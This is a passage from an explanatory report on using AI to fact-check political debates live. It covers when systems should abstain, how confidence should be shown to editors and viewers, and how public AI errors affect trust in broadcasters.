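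How a test scores non-answers can reverse its conclusion. Talbot and Olson use a "fail rate" that adds non-answers to repeated falsehoods. On that measure, the chatbots improved from 49% to 35% between the two Augusts. A developer trying to lower the fail rate would have no reason to make a chatbot decline when unsure, since a guess might be right.

The rise in falsehoods is less certain than the fall in non-answers. NewsGuard uses different claims each time, and the rate of falsehoods jumped from 20% in July 2025 to 35% in August. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28% for January. The public summary of the January audit gives no rate of non-answers, and the summary of the May 2026 audit of 11 chatbots gives no rates at all.

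None of these figures measures the error rate in ordinary use. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the audits imitate three kinds of user, including people asking leading questions and people trying to produce propaganda. Every claim they test is also false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The audits therefore can't measure whether a chatbot abstains on true claims only when it should.

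A chatbot can also express doubt where few people will notice it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test with NewsGuard in which six chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR didn't count such answers as debunks, which seems like the right standard for a live display with room for perhaps one line.

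Answering less often doesn't make a system careful. NPR also tested the AI summaries that appear above search results. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked the story. Bing showed one for fewer than half and usually failed to debunk the story, so whatever decides when Bing shows a summary doesn't seem to predict well whether it will be right.

### Teaching a model to abstain

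Models have some internal signal of when to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option not to answer. The models mostly abstained on questions where their confidence had been low the first time. When the researchers strengthened the internal signal for high confidence in one model, that model abstained less often. When they weakened the signal, it abstained more often.

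However, each model learned its own threshold in training, without regard to the consequences for a newsroom. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on so few questions (4%) that Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. When Zong and colleagues tried this on the obscure questions in PopQA, without web search, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70% and Llama 3 only 0.2%.

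The researchers' prompt, I-CALM, adds the scoring rule and the principles that improved GPT-5 mini's calibration. To check whether the model declined the right questions, they afterwards made it guess on each one it had declined. It had declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and answered 81% of those it would have got right. Compared with a plain prompt, the error rate among its answers fell from 53% to 36%, while the share of questions it answered fell from 97% to 56%.

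The model did not follow the scoring rule literally, though. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and abstaining earned 0.4, so the model should have answered only when its confidence was above (1 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 70%. If it had followed this rule with calibrated confidence, at least 70% of its answers would have been right, but only 64% were.

More extreme scores make this clearer. In a version of the prompt without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which should have stopped the model answering below 99.4% confidence. The error rate among its answers hardly changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points cut the error rate to 28.5%. But with that reward the model should never have answered, and it still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

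A newsroom therefore shouldn't tell the model how it weighs wrong answers against abstentions and expect the model to work out when to abstain. Collecting a confidence score and applying the cut-off in ordinary code is safer. For GPT-5 mini, a plain cut-off on stated confidence produced slightly fewer errors than I-CALM when both answered the same share of questions (32% against 36%). I-CALM did better on the other two models, so a newsroom might use such a prompt to get better confidence scores and still leave the final decision to the code.

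Developers can also build the costs into training. An earlier method, TruthRL, gives a model a positive reward for a right answer, a negative one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining, much like the publishing rule. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, refine this in two ways. First, a wrong answer costs more if the model was confident in it:

reward = ±1 − 0.5 × (confidence − outcome)²

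The first term is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the outcome is 1 or 0 respectively. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −1.41, and one at 30% scores −1.05.

Second, the reward for abstaining depends on how often the model is right when it answers the same question. During training, the model responds to each question several times. If it gives one right answer and five wrong ones, the reward for abstaining is 0.44. If it gives five right and one wrong, the reward is −0.44, because the model evidently could have answered. Across two models and three sets of questions, CalibraRL reduced the expected calibration error by an average of 31%.

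By default, CalibraRL encourages the model to abstain only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. That would suit someone for whom an error does as much harm as a right answer does good. A developer training a model for broadcast would have to raise that threshold, increase the penalty for errors, and then check that the model hadn't learned to decline every difficult claim.

### The case against silence

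So far silence has counted as zero, but it often has a cost. If leaving a claim unanswered does harm D, the system should publish when

p > (C − D) ÷ (B + C)

With C at 9B and D at 2B, the cut-off falls from 90% to 70%. D is probably large for a false claim about how to vote on election day, because the harm is done before anyone can publish a full check. It is small for a boast that viewers will forget by the end of the debate. Silence can also do harm when a claim is true, by leaving viewers in doubt about it.

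Viewers can also mistake silence for approval. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which labelling some false headlines made people think the unlabelled ones were more accurate. If a system refutes 12 of a candidate's claims and says nothing about the other 30, some viewers may assume that it found those 30 true, when it may have failed to settle them or never detected them. This is a reason to tell viewers when a claim is unresolved, though they may not read "unsure" as intended, and to publish "supported" verdicts as well as refutations. Community Notes has the opposite policy. X's users wrote 2,981 notes confirming that questioned posts were accurate, and its rules prevented all of them from appearing under the posts.

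For a broadcaster, the most serious objection to abstention is that it can favour one side even when every published verdict is right. Suppose two candidates each make ten false claims. One is a former minister with a long record, and the system finds enough evidence to refute eight of the former minister's claims. The other is new to politics, and the system can refute only four. Viewers would conclude that the former minister lies twice as often.

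The subjects that candidates talk about could have a similar effect. On X, Wack and Warren found that about 21% of questioned posts on crime and law had received a Community Note of any kind, compared with 11% of those on the economy. A machine's gaps would be different, because volunteers choose what to write notes about, but some subjects will still be easier for a machine to check than others. A candidate could also exploit the gaps by making claims that nobody publishes data on.

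Lowering the cut-off for the newcomer would even out the number of refutations, but only by publishing more wrong verdicts about that candidate. It would be better to record coverage separately for each candidate during the debate and send human fact-checkers first to the held claims of the candidate the system is checking less.

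## How uncertainty reaches editors and viewers

Editors and viewers need different displays of uncertainty, even when both are based on the same confidence score. An editor who learns that a verdict is doubtful can replay the audio, open the source or hold the claim, but a viewer can only decide whether to believe the caption, and may have five seconds to read it while the candidate keeps talking.

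### What an editor's screen should show

In the earlier example, a candidate says of her rival, "When he ran the department, violent crime went up 15%, at least in the cities." If the system refutes this with 70% confidence, an editor can't tell from that number what to do next. A more useful screen might look like this, again with invented details.

| On the screen | Example | What the editor can catch |
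|---|---|---|
| Audio clip and transcript | "violent crime went up 15%, at least in the cities" | A misheard number or the wrong speaker |
| Claim as rewritten | "Violent crime rose 15% while Smith was interior minister." | The rewrite has dropped the cities |
| Evidence, with source and date | National statistics: violent crime up 4% | The figure covers the whole country |
| Verdict and confidence | Refuted, 70% | Too doubtful to publish as it stands |
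| Reason for doubt | No figures found for cities | What to look for next |

An editor who reads the first three rows can see that the system checked a broader claim than the candidate made.

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers from five continents in June and July 2024 for *Show Me the Work*. Several didn't understand how their tools calculated confidence or how to interpret it. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a 70% score with no explanation would make him more sceptical, but that he would love a tool that gave the reason, such as a source whose author had often had papers retracted. A third, who had been about 50% sure that something was AI-generated, was reassured when the tool's score made him more confident, though this helps only if the tool is well calibrated. The interviewees seem to have encountered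 such scores mainly in detectors of AI-generated media, and ten interviews can't show how common any of these reactions is.

A newsroom could use its own records to show what a confidence score means. Beside a score of 74%, the screen could show that 37 of the last 50 verdicts with similar scores were right. But with only 50 verdicts, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 74% from 65%. Showing both scores as one band would be more honest.

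In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of such a screen people use. They showed eight claims each to 208 online participants who were not fact-checkers. With every claim, participants saw an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could click to open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research, a choice similar to an editor's decision to publish or hold.

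Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the certainty score in 31%. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to evidence on other websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. A review screen should therefore show the relevant passage itself, with a link to the rest.

In this experiment, right and wrong verdicts had high and low certainty scores equally often, so the scores did not indicate accuracy. They still influenced participants, who used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. There were only eight claims, so part of that gap may be due to the particular claims. The scores were also easy to misread. One verdict was "False" with 31% certainty. If "true" and "false" are the only options, an editor who read this as a 31% probability that the claim was false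 would conclude that it was probably true.

Explaining the doubt had no clear effect. Participants used wrong verdicts 32% of the time with an explanation of the doubt, 36% with no explanation and 39% with an explanation of the verdict. These differences could easily be due to chance. Perhaps participants already had what they needed from the evidence, or perhaps the explanations weren't good enough. Some participants found them contradictory.

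The idea behind these explanations is sound because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, neither a percentage nor "I'm not sure" shows where the doubt comes from. The explanations came from CLUE, a method that Sun, Warren and colleagues introduced in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) to fill this gap. CLUE finds phrases in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict, and has the model explain how they affect its certainty. People rated these explanations more helpful than ones from an ordinary prompt. But when the researchers inserted extra words into the text, the explanations were only slightly more likely to mention the words that changed the model's uncertainty (a correlation of about 0.10 at best), so a fluent explanation may not give the real reason for the model's doubt.

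CLUE also requires access to the model's internal workings, which is unavailable for many commercial models. For live use, showing reasons that ordinary code can establish would be safer, such as "two transcripts give different numbers" or "the newest source is 14 months old".

### Editors in a hurry

Human review reduces errors but doesn't remove them. In *Show me the evidence*, participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Suppose an editor used verdicts at the same rates with a system that is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 verdicts, the editor would publish about 66 right ones and 3 or 4 wrong ones, and hold back 24 right ones. The error rate among published verdicts would fall from 10% to about 5%. A professional should do better than these participants, but might have 15 seconds to decide instead of five minutes.

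*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a pathology experiment on the effects of time pressure. It measured how far people moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Among 28 participants, the average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase (p = 0.017). This shows that people relied on the AI more when hurried, but it does not show that they followed more wrong advice.

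Extra time may not keep editors from accepting wrong AI verdicts. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide, yet they tended to defer to wrong AI advice more often. The increase in deference was only a trend, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that editors will be harder to mislead when a verdict matters.

A more promising approach is to show the evidence before the verdict. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical decisions, describes systems that delay the AI's recommendation or ask people for a provisional decision first. A newsroom could show the editor the clip, the claim and the evidence, have them press a key for "true", "false" or "can't tell", and only then reveal the system's verdict. If the verdict differed from the editor's answer, the claim would go on hold. This would add a second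 or two if the editor was going to read the evidence anyway.

Newsrooms that copy Full Fact's practice of having at least two people review everything should also have at least one of them form a view before reading the AI's explanation. *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking* (Lim, 2023) compared five kinds of explanation in an experiment with 180 people. The explanations had limited effects on whether people agreed with an automated fact-checker, but made their judgements more alike. If both editors have read the same explanation, the second approval is therefore a weaker check than it seems.

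A newsroom can measure over-reliance directly by replaying an old debate at full speed, inserting some verdicts it knows to be wrong, and counting how many of those its editors approve.

### Percentages and ranges for viewers

Broadcasters may worry that admitting doubt will make audiences trust them less. The best-known experiments on this are four online studies, with 4,249 people in total, which van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, one group read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the estimate without the range, but was told that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Other groups read similar texts about tigers or global temperature.

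The table shows the combined results of the four experiments as differences from the group that was told nothing about uncertainty. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Effect on | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
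| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range made people notice the uncertainty with little loss of trust. The statement in words reduced trust more. The word "estimated" on its own didn't make the number seem uncertain. In an experiment with migration figures, people's attitudes to immigration didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty, which is encouraging for fact-checking political debates.

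The researchers then tested three versions of an article on the live BBC News website on 15 October 2019. The versions gave the UK unemployment rate as 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 participants, the range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (by 0.19 standard deviations) but had no significant effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. The test didn't include the longer statement in words, which had lowered trust the most in the online experiments. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for COVID-19 statistics. Among its 10,519 participants, a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

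Viewers may not accept "False, 70% confident" as calmly as they accept a range around a statistic. The range describes how far off the statistic might be, whereas the 70% is the chance that the AI's verdict is right. Viewers could misread the 70% as meaning that 70% of the claim is false, or that 70% of experts reject it. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. If viewers treat confidence scores the same way, they will notice that a caption has a percentage but make little distinction between 70% and 90%.

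### "Likely", "I'm not sure" and graded labels

Words are quicker to read than percentages, but small changes of wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's". The rate for "Most likely" was 84%, the same as for "I am sure". Every rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the figures are rough. Still, an editor who swaps "pretty sure" for "pretty certain" to avoid repetition may change how many viewers believe the verdict. A newsroom that uses words should always use the same phrase for a given band of confidence.

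In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such phrases stop people from following wrong answers. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. For two groups, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with an expression of doubt. The table shows the percentage of participants' final answers that were right.

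| What participants saw | All questions | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 74.2 | 77.9 | 64.7 |
| AI answers without doubt | 63.9 | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| "It's not clear, but…" on half | 67.9 | 88.7 | 40.1 |
| "I'm not sure, but…" on half | 72.8 | 90.2 | 47.8 |

Adding "I'm not sure" to AI answers raised people's overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points compared with answers that expressed no doubt. The smaller gain from "It's not clear" could be due to chance. Even with "I'm not sure", people still followed many wrong answers, and those who saw the phrase were less willing to use the system in future (2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale).

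The benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. Within the "I'm not sure" group, adding the phrase to a right answer lowered participants' accuracy by about 4 points, and adding it to a wrong one raised it by about 8. By those figures, the phrase helps only if the AI's answer has less than about a 70% chance of being right. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that a broadcaster whose system is usually right shouldn't add the same expression of doubt to every verdict.

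Hedged wording can also hide the verdict. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. The AI was always right on the factual claims, but it hedged some of its responses, such as "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro". Across both kinds of statement, people moved away from the AI's position 19% of the time. The figure fell to 12% when the researchers used the position that people thought the AI had taken, so some of the movement came from misreading the response. People were more likely to move away when the AI expressed low confidence. A caption should therefore give its verdict in a plain word and state any doubt separately.

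A graded label such as "weak", "moderate" or "strong" evidence has fixed wording and takes little time to read, but viewers may not know what it is grading. On a small caption, they could easily confuse "mostly false", which describes a claim that is partly true, with "probably false", which describes a verdict that might be wrong. In *Show Me the Work*, some fact-checkers valued labels because people understand them instantly, but also thought they oversimplify. One argued for publishing "unverifiable" verdicts, because the absence of good data can show readers that a popular myth has little evidence behind it. The interviews didn't test these informed opinions on an audience.

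### When the AI is unsure about a headline

An "unsure" verdict can make people more likely to believe something false. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans. Half said whether they believed each headline, and half said whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, some could choose whether to see those fact-checks, and some saw fact-checks written by people. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and its verdicts were lopsided.

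| Headlines | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The researchers measured how well people told true headlines from false ones by taking the share of true headlines they believed and subtracting the share of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks widened this gap by 18 percentage points. When participants had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, the gap narrowed by 4.5 points, though that change could be due to chance. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in false headlines it labeled as uncertain rose by 9.12 points.

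The last figure is based on just two headlines, and the true effect could plausibly be from about 2 to 16 points. The effect may be partly due to wording, since ChatGPT's unsure answers often included phrases like "It is possible that", which some people may have read as mild support. Others may have assumed that ChatGPT would have called a false headline false.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses these data and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, counting every "unsure" as wrong. If "unsure" counts as abstaining, ChatGPT judged 62.5% of the headlines and got 84% of those right. Neither figure shows that 13 of the 15 headlines ChatGPT was unsure about were true. In this test, "unsure" was therefore a fairly good sign that a headline was true, though readers had no way of knowing that. A newsroom should check how its own unresolved claims turn out. If most prove true, viewers who take "unverified"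 to mean "false" will usually be wrong.

### One claim, four captions

Suppose the editor restores the words "in the cities" to the crime claim and the system searches again. National figures show a 4% rise, but the figures for cities aren't due until next month. The system assigns 70% confidence to "refuted" because a 15% rise in the cities would be surprising given the small national rise.

Assuming viewers read three words a second, a five-second caption can have 15 words. Each version below uses six of them for the claim, because viewers of Squash could attach a rating to the wrong statement.

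| Format | Caption | Gains | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Violent crime up 15% in cities? AI verdict: false, 70% confident. | Shows how large the doubt is | Has two percentages that measure different things |
| Word | Violent crime up 15% in cities? Probably false, according to our AI check. | Reads like ordinary speech | "Probably" means different things to different viewers |
| Graded label | Violent crime up 15% in cities? Evidence against: moderate. | Uses a scale that regular viewers can learn | New viewers don't know what "moderate" means |
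| What is missing | Violent crime up 15% in cities? No city figures yet. Nationally, up 4%. | Gives the reason for doubt and a fact to go on | Some viewers may read it as a hidden "false", others as "maybe true" |

The fourth caption is the best for this claim. With a 90% cut-off for publishing verdicts, the first three shouldn't go out. The fourth gives no verdict, and both of its statements would stay true even if the candidate turned out to be right. The editor still has to confirm that the city figures don't exist, perhaps by checking the statistics office's release calendar, because the search may have missed them.

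At 95% confidence, however, a plain "false" with the official figure is probably better than any of the hedged versions, because Kim and colleagues' results suggest that expressing doubt about a correct answer makes people less accurate.

These choices need testing on viewers. None of the experiments above tested captions that disappear while a candidate is still speaking. A broadcaster could show viewers the same debate clip with different captions, then ask whether they believed the claim and what they thought the caption meant. The test would need nearly 500 people per caption, each judging one claim, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 9 points in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. It should include true claims as well as false ones, because a caption that makes viewers doubt everything would appear to work if tested only on false claims.

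### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the hearing

So far the example has assumed that the system heard the candidate correctly. Suppose instead that it is 70% sure she said "15%" and, if she did, 98% sure of its verdict. For another claim, it is 98% sure of the words and 70% sure of the verdict. If a misheard claim always gets a wrong verdict, both have the same overall confidence:

0.70 × 0.98 ≈ 0.69

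An editor can probably settle the first claim in a few seconds by replaying the clip, but the second needs more evidence. The review screen should therefore show the two kinds of doubt separately and put the competing transcripts next to the play button.

Broadcasters should rarely need to tell viewers about the first kind, because the editor can usually resolve it before broadcast. If noise has drowned out the number for everyone, the broadcaster can say that it couldn't make out the figure. It shouldn't use a caption like "No official figure yet", which would wrongly suggest that the problem is a lack of statistics. Repeating the claim in the caption also helps viewers notice mistakes. If they heard "15%" and read "50%", they know not to trust the verdict.

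Keeping the two scores separate also matters for fairness between candidates. A Nigerian journalist in *Show Me the Work* said that most AI tools don't understand African accents and couldn't identify what he was saying. If a system has similar trouble with one candidate in a debate, more of that candidate's claims will get low scores. If the scores were combined, viewers would repeatedly see "uncertain" beside that candidate's name and might reasonably conclude that the candidate was careless with facts. The newsroom could see from separate scores that it needed a better microphone feed or a different speech-recognition model.

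## How public errors affect trust in the AI and the broadcaster

Suppose a broadcaster labels a candidate's claim false in a caption during a debate, then discovers an hour later that its AI system transcribed a number incorrectly and the claim was true. Viewers may lose trust in the system, the broadcaster, or fact-checking in general. One viewer may conclude that the journalists are honest but have poor software, which the broadcaster can replace fairly easily. Another may decide that the journalists are biased and are using the software as an excuse, which damages a reputation the broadcaster can't replace.

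### More trust and better-placed trust

Losing some trust in an AI can be good when people trusted it too much. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) explains that people who trust an AI too little reject help that would have improved their decisions, while people who trust it too much can do worse than either the AI or a person working alone. Trust is well placed when people rely on a system about as much as its accuracy warrants and, ideally, believe its verdicts only when they are right.

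Suppose a system gives 100 verdicts and 80 are right. If viewers believe 80% of the verdicts regardless of which are right, they believe 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. If they believe 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, they believe 72 right ones and 8 wrong ones. Viewers believe 80 verdicts in both cases, but half as many wrong ones in the second.

Surveys mostly measure how much people trust AI rather than whether they trust the right answers. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 put weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7%. Among active users, 44% trusted AI-generated news and only 4% regularly clicked through to the original sources. The same report put trust in news overall at 37%, its lowest since 2015 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks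 that protect public service media*, 2026). People who distrust chatbots mostly don't use them, so the 44% and 37% figures don't show that people trust chatbots more than journalists.

People who get news from chatbots often can't tell whether it is right. In a US survey described in Pew Research Center's *Study*, about half said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate, and only 24% found it easy to tell what was true.

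A broadcaster that shows AI verdicts under its own name also starts at a disadvantage. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) concludes from a nine-country survey that audiences use AI to find information but still don't want it making their news.

### Do people abandon an AI that makes mistakes?

Early research on simple forecasting tools suggested that people stop using a tool after seeing it make even minor mistakes, and judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Newer experiments with language models have had different results.

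In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The bidding rules made it sensible to bid what the chance was worth to them.

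| Failures seen | Average bid | Value of a chance at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the success rate multiplied by the reward. More errors reduced trust only slightly. The value of using the tool fell by 20 cents between the first and last rows, while bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants trusted the good tool too little and the bad one about the right amount. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted that they could.

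Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on simple diagrams to damage trust more than failures on complex ones. The difference was only 1 or 2 cents and could easily be due to chance. Mistakes on easy tasks may reduce trust in the tool no more than mistakes on hard ones. This may not hold for live fact-checking, where a mistake can harm someone's reputation in a way that a badly drawn diagram doesn't.

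In the diagram experiment, everyone could see when the tool had failed, but viewers of a debate usually can't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an advisor, usually an AI. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for, so that it was always right, right half the time or never right.

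When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an always-correct AI 67% of the time and an always-wrong AI 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the correct AI 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, and the two were about equally persuasive. The questions were hard enough that people in an earlier trial got 47% of them right, about the same as guessing between the two options, so participants had little chance of catching the AI's errors by themselves.

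Trust in the AI also started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In one experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, the opposite of algorithm aversion.

If viewers react in the same way, a broadcaster can show wrong verdicts for months without losing trust, provided nobody points them out. Viewers need its corrections to judge the system. But political viewers may learn less from corrections than these participants learned from feedback. The participants had no stake in the answers to the puzzles, and the researchers' feedback was beyond dispute, whereas a candidate's supporters may reject the correction as well as the verdict.

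### Who gets the blame

Shared branding is the most direct way for an AI's error to damage a news organisation. The best evidence on how often this could happen comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in May and June 2025. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

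In the study, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study defines this as something that could materially mislead the user. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, while the other three assistants averaged about 34%.

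Among answers that cited one of the participating broadcasters, 15% misrepresented its content with significant inaccuracies. This figure matters more for a broadcaster's reputation than the broader one. Perplexity, for example, cited Czech Radio for the claim that Czech law bans surrogacy, although surrogacy is in a legal grey area there. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical segment on Radio France as if it were news.

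The questions included a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, so the assistants probably named the broadcasters in their answers more often than they would in ordinary use. The journalists were also rating how AI companies treated their own employers' work. But many of the errors are too plain for either point to explain.

The figures are old for AI. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen to 37%, from 51% in a smaller test the BBC ran a few months earlier. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026), a later round-up of three other audits, suggests that the problem has partly shifted, with chatbots getting facts right but failing on context and judgement.

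The BBC also asked 2,000 UK adults who should answer for such errors. In Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, the results look like this:

| View | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|
| AI providers should ensure accuracy | 36% |
| Government or regulators should set and enforce rules | 31% |
| News providers should carry responsibility for content under their name | 23% |
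| The news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news | 35% |

The first three answers add up to 90%, so people probably had to choose one. The last seems to come from a separate agree-or-disagree question, which would explain why 23% put the responsibility on news providers in one case and 35% in the other. The EBU and BBC also report, from the BBC's research, that 42% of adults would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. All these questions were hypothetical, and people often react less strongly to a real error than they say they would. But the results all suggest that a sizeable minority would blame a news organisation for a mistake it didn't make.

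Trust also passes from the news brand to the AI. *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK, carried out for a publishers' trade body. More than 90% of people who completely trusted the source an AI answer cited also trusted the answer, compared with about 25% of those who neither trusted nor distrusted the source and about 10% of those who completely distrusted it. This may simply be because some people are more trusting in general, and the trade body has a stake in the result because it wants AI companies to pay its members. Still, the result is consistent with the BBC's. A broadcaster that puts its logo on an AI verdict makes viewers more likely to believe the verdict, even when it is wrong.

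In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a human adviser's errors reduced people's trust in the adviser, and it made no significant difference whether an AI assistant stepped in before the error, after it or not at all. If viewers judge editors the same way, blaming the software that suggested a wrong verdict will do little to protect the editor who approved it.

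### Apple's false alerts under the BBC's name

Apple's news summaries are the clearest real case of an AI error appearing under a broadcaster's name. In December 2024, Apple brought its Apple Intelligence features to the UK, including one that combined several notifications from the same app into one short summary. For a news app, the summary appeared on the lock screen beside the news organisation's icon.

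Within days, a summary of BBC News alerts included the false claim that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione was in custody, accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson. The other two items in the notification, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, which probably made the false one easier to believe. The BBC complained to Apple and reported the complaint on 13 December. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called on Apple to withdraw the feature.

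Apple left the summary feature running, and in early January 2025 a summary under the BBC's name said that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, though he had not yet played the final. Another said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, but the story was about a different player. On 6 January, Apple said that a software update would make it clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text.

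A clearer label might have moved some of the blame from the BBC to Apple, but people would still have received the same false news. On 16 January, 34 days after the BBC reported its complaint, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software. The change reached ordinary users later that month.

The BBC hadn't written or approved the summaries, and it couldn't switch them off on other people's phones. It could only complain and publish stories about the errors. Nobody knows how much trust it lost, because there are no measurements from before and after the errors. The BBC clearly thought the risk was serious. In February 2025, Deborah Turness, who ran BBC News, asked how long it would be before an AI-distorted headline did significant real-world harm, according to Tech.co's *Study*.

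A broadcaster that displays AI verdicts during a debate would be in a weaker position than the BBC, because it would have chosen the system and put the verdict on screen. There is no well-documented case from 2026 of a broadcaster airing a wrong AI verdict on a politician, so we can still only infer how viewers would react.

### Partisan readings and repeated clips

In a debate, viewers will notice whose claim the system got wrong. Suppose a fair system wrongly refutes three true claims in a debate, and each error is equally likely to hit either candidate. The chance that all three hit the same candidate is

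2 × (½)³ = ¼

so in one such debate in four, a system with no bias at all would make every mistake against one side. That candidate's supporters would have what looks like proof. Over ten debates the errors would probably even out, but few people will add them up unless the broadcaster does it for them.

Clips make this worse because they show the error without the verdicts around it. Someone who watches a whole debate may see 48 verdicts, 45 of them right, while someone who sees only a clip of a mistake sees a single wrong verdict. If a million people watch the debate and three million others see the clip, three quarters of the people who have seen the system have only seen it make a mistake.

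Chatbots are less exposed to this risk. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from March to May 2025 and found that its replies typically reached only small audiences. Some of Grok's errors, such as those about the Israel–Iran war, became news stories, but most were probably seen only by the person who had asked. A caption on a national debate reaches all viewers at once, and the campaign of a candidate who objects to it will have a recording.

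### Accurate corrections can cost trust too

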